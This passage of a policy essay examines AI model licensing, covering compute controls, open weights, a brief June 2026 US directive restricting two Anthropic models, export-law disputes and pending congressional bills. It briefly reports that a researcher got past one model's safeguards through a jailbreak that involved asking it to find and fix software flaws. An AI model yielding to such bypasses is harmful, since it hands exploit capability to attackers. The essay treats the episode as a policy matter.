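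Controlling access to computing power is much less effective once a model's weights are public. Running K3 on 16 H200s for a day takes 384 chip-hours, about a ten-thousandth of what it took to train K3's predecessor. That costs about $1,900 at Amazon's price, and the job looks like any other customer's to the cloud company.

Controls on compute are therefore best at delaying the wide availability of a dangerous capability. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so the delay might be shorter than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, unless the controls also covered the leading open developers. The value of a delay of months depends on what people do with it. Software companies could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same capability, much as researchers who discover a security hole keep quiet until the maker has issued a fix. A few months might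 achieve little against a biological threat, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States briefly required a licence for access to two of the most capable closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, and offered Mythos 5 only to selected users. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them.

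The trouble began when a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether the person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

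Anthropic disputed the danger after reviewing a report of the jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It considered the results minor and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that officials would halt nearly all frontier model releases if they applied this standard to everyone.

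On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The first of these partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended, since defenders got the tool before the public did.

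Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 began to return the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

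The episode was a case of licensing on grounds of danger, not scarcity. The licence worked as soon as Anthropic complied, because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. The government could not have done the same to Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published a month later.

The episode was a poor model for future licensing. Officials published no criteria that Anthropic could have met in advance, and nothing about the decision appeared in the Federal Register, where the American government publishes its rules. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in a statute.

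A defender of the directive can reply that no statute was available and that a serious jailbreak had to be dealt with before one could be passed. This is a good answer if the jailbreak was serious, but the public evidence does not settle whether it was, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down. If similar tools were freely on sale, though, switching off one of them did little for safety. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks this made the restriction hard to sustain. A dangerous model is still dangerous when alternatives exist, but the government gains less by licensing that model alone.

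### Whether access is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers over exports. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services. That rule applies to specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the licence requirement covered people from every country.

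The main dispute is about what counts as an export. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5, however, sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing its weights or code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that the possibility of accessing a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was pending in Congress in June, which suggests that its supporters thought the bureau lacked it.

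The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a rough copy, access starts to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. With much effort, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an individual answer could be controlled technology if somebody needs it to develop a controlled item. This might apply to an answer containing a weapon design, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

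A court may never rule on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its service on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Legion's claims included that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the requirement a week later, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for.

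### Why export rules do not cover published weights

Export law fits the transfer of weights much better than it fits access to a hosted model, because someone who receives the weights has the whole technology. But the rules exclude published material. Technology or software counts as published if its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution.

The Biden administration applied this exclusion to AI in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models of any size. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have needed a licence to sell the weights to a single bank in a restricted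 country, but not to post them for anyone in the world to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it.

There are two reasons to exclude published material from export licensing, even though the exclusion seems at odds with keeping dangerous capabilities from foreign governments. A licence to export something that anyone can download would be pointless. The exclusion also protects the freedom to publish, which is why it covers books and scientific papers. The first reason applies only after publication, so it does not explain why the original upload should be exempt.

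The government could make weights an exception to the exclusion. It did this with encryption software in the 1990s, which led to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit. Courts have not decided whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any scheme to license them should include First Amendment protections whether or not they are.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might also have used the exclusion, since Fable 5 was widely available. The argument is awkward for both sides. If giving someone access to a model does not release it, giving millions of people access does not publish it. But if access is a release, as the government assumed, a model open to the general public begins to look published, although Anthropic's terms of service would count against that conclusion because they restrict what users may do.

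An exception for weights would not cover models that foreign companies publish from abroad. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61 per cent of the tokens handled in mid-2026 by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since large companies often deal directly with a developer, but the figure shows how much use a licence that binds only American developers would miss. The Chinese government could also restrict those models, and it proposed new export controls in the autumn. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the government wants to show that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now.

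Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint. A government that limits them can slow a foreign company's work on its next open model, but it cannot recall models already published.

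### What current proposals would license or block

Calls for a full licence go back to 2023. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who wanted a licensing regime that would stop people from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. They also cite a poll from that spring in which 70 per cent of Americans supported advance approval for some AI systems. The main bills in Congress are narrower than a full licence.

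The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House with Democratic support, would license auditors instead of models. Rep. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that a Commerce Department official would license independent verification organisations to examine the largest developers. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

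According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This power would have given Lutnick a clearer basis for acting in June, but he would have had to show a much larger danger than a narrow jailbreak.

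In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a decision in federal court.

An older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to Altman's licence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

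| Measure | What needs permission or a test | What officials could stop | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Foreign access to two models | That access | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors need a licence | Models posing an imminent catastrophe | In House committees, September 2026 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | No licence reported | Release of a model judged unsafe | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
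| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Models above a compute threshold need a test | Sale of untested models | Introduced in 2025 |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. The sponsors would have to introduce it again.

If officials do nothing, a model that needs a licence can't be released, whereas one that is only subject to a power to block can. Suppose developers want to release 40 models in a year and the authority has enough experts to examine 10. The other 30 would have to wait under a licence but could be released unexamined under a power to block. A licence is safer if a single bad release could be catastrophic, and a power to block is better if most releases are harmless and delay does a lot of harm. The difference would matter in practice because skilled examiners are scarce.

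The distinction matters even more for open weights. Officials who fail to examine a hosted model in time can still order the company to withdraw it, as Lutnick did, but they can't block an open model once its weights have been uploaded. A sensible law might therefore let developers release hosted models unless officials object, but require approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model above some level of danger. That would place a heavier burden on open developers, many of whom have less money than the companies running closed models, so the threshold would have to be high and the test quick and cheap.

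Such licensing would also apply unevenly across borders. An American authority could refuse to let OpenAI publish a model as capable as K3, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing one. It could only forbid American companies from hosting Moonshot's next model and limit the chips Moonshot uses to build it.
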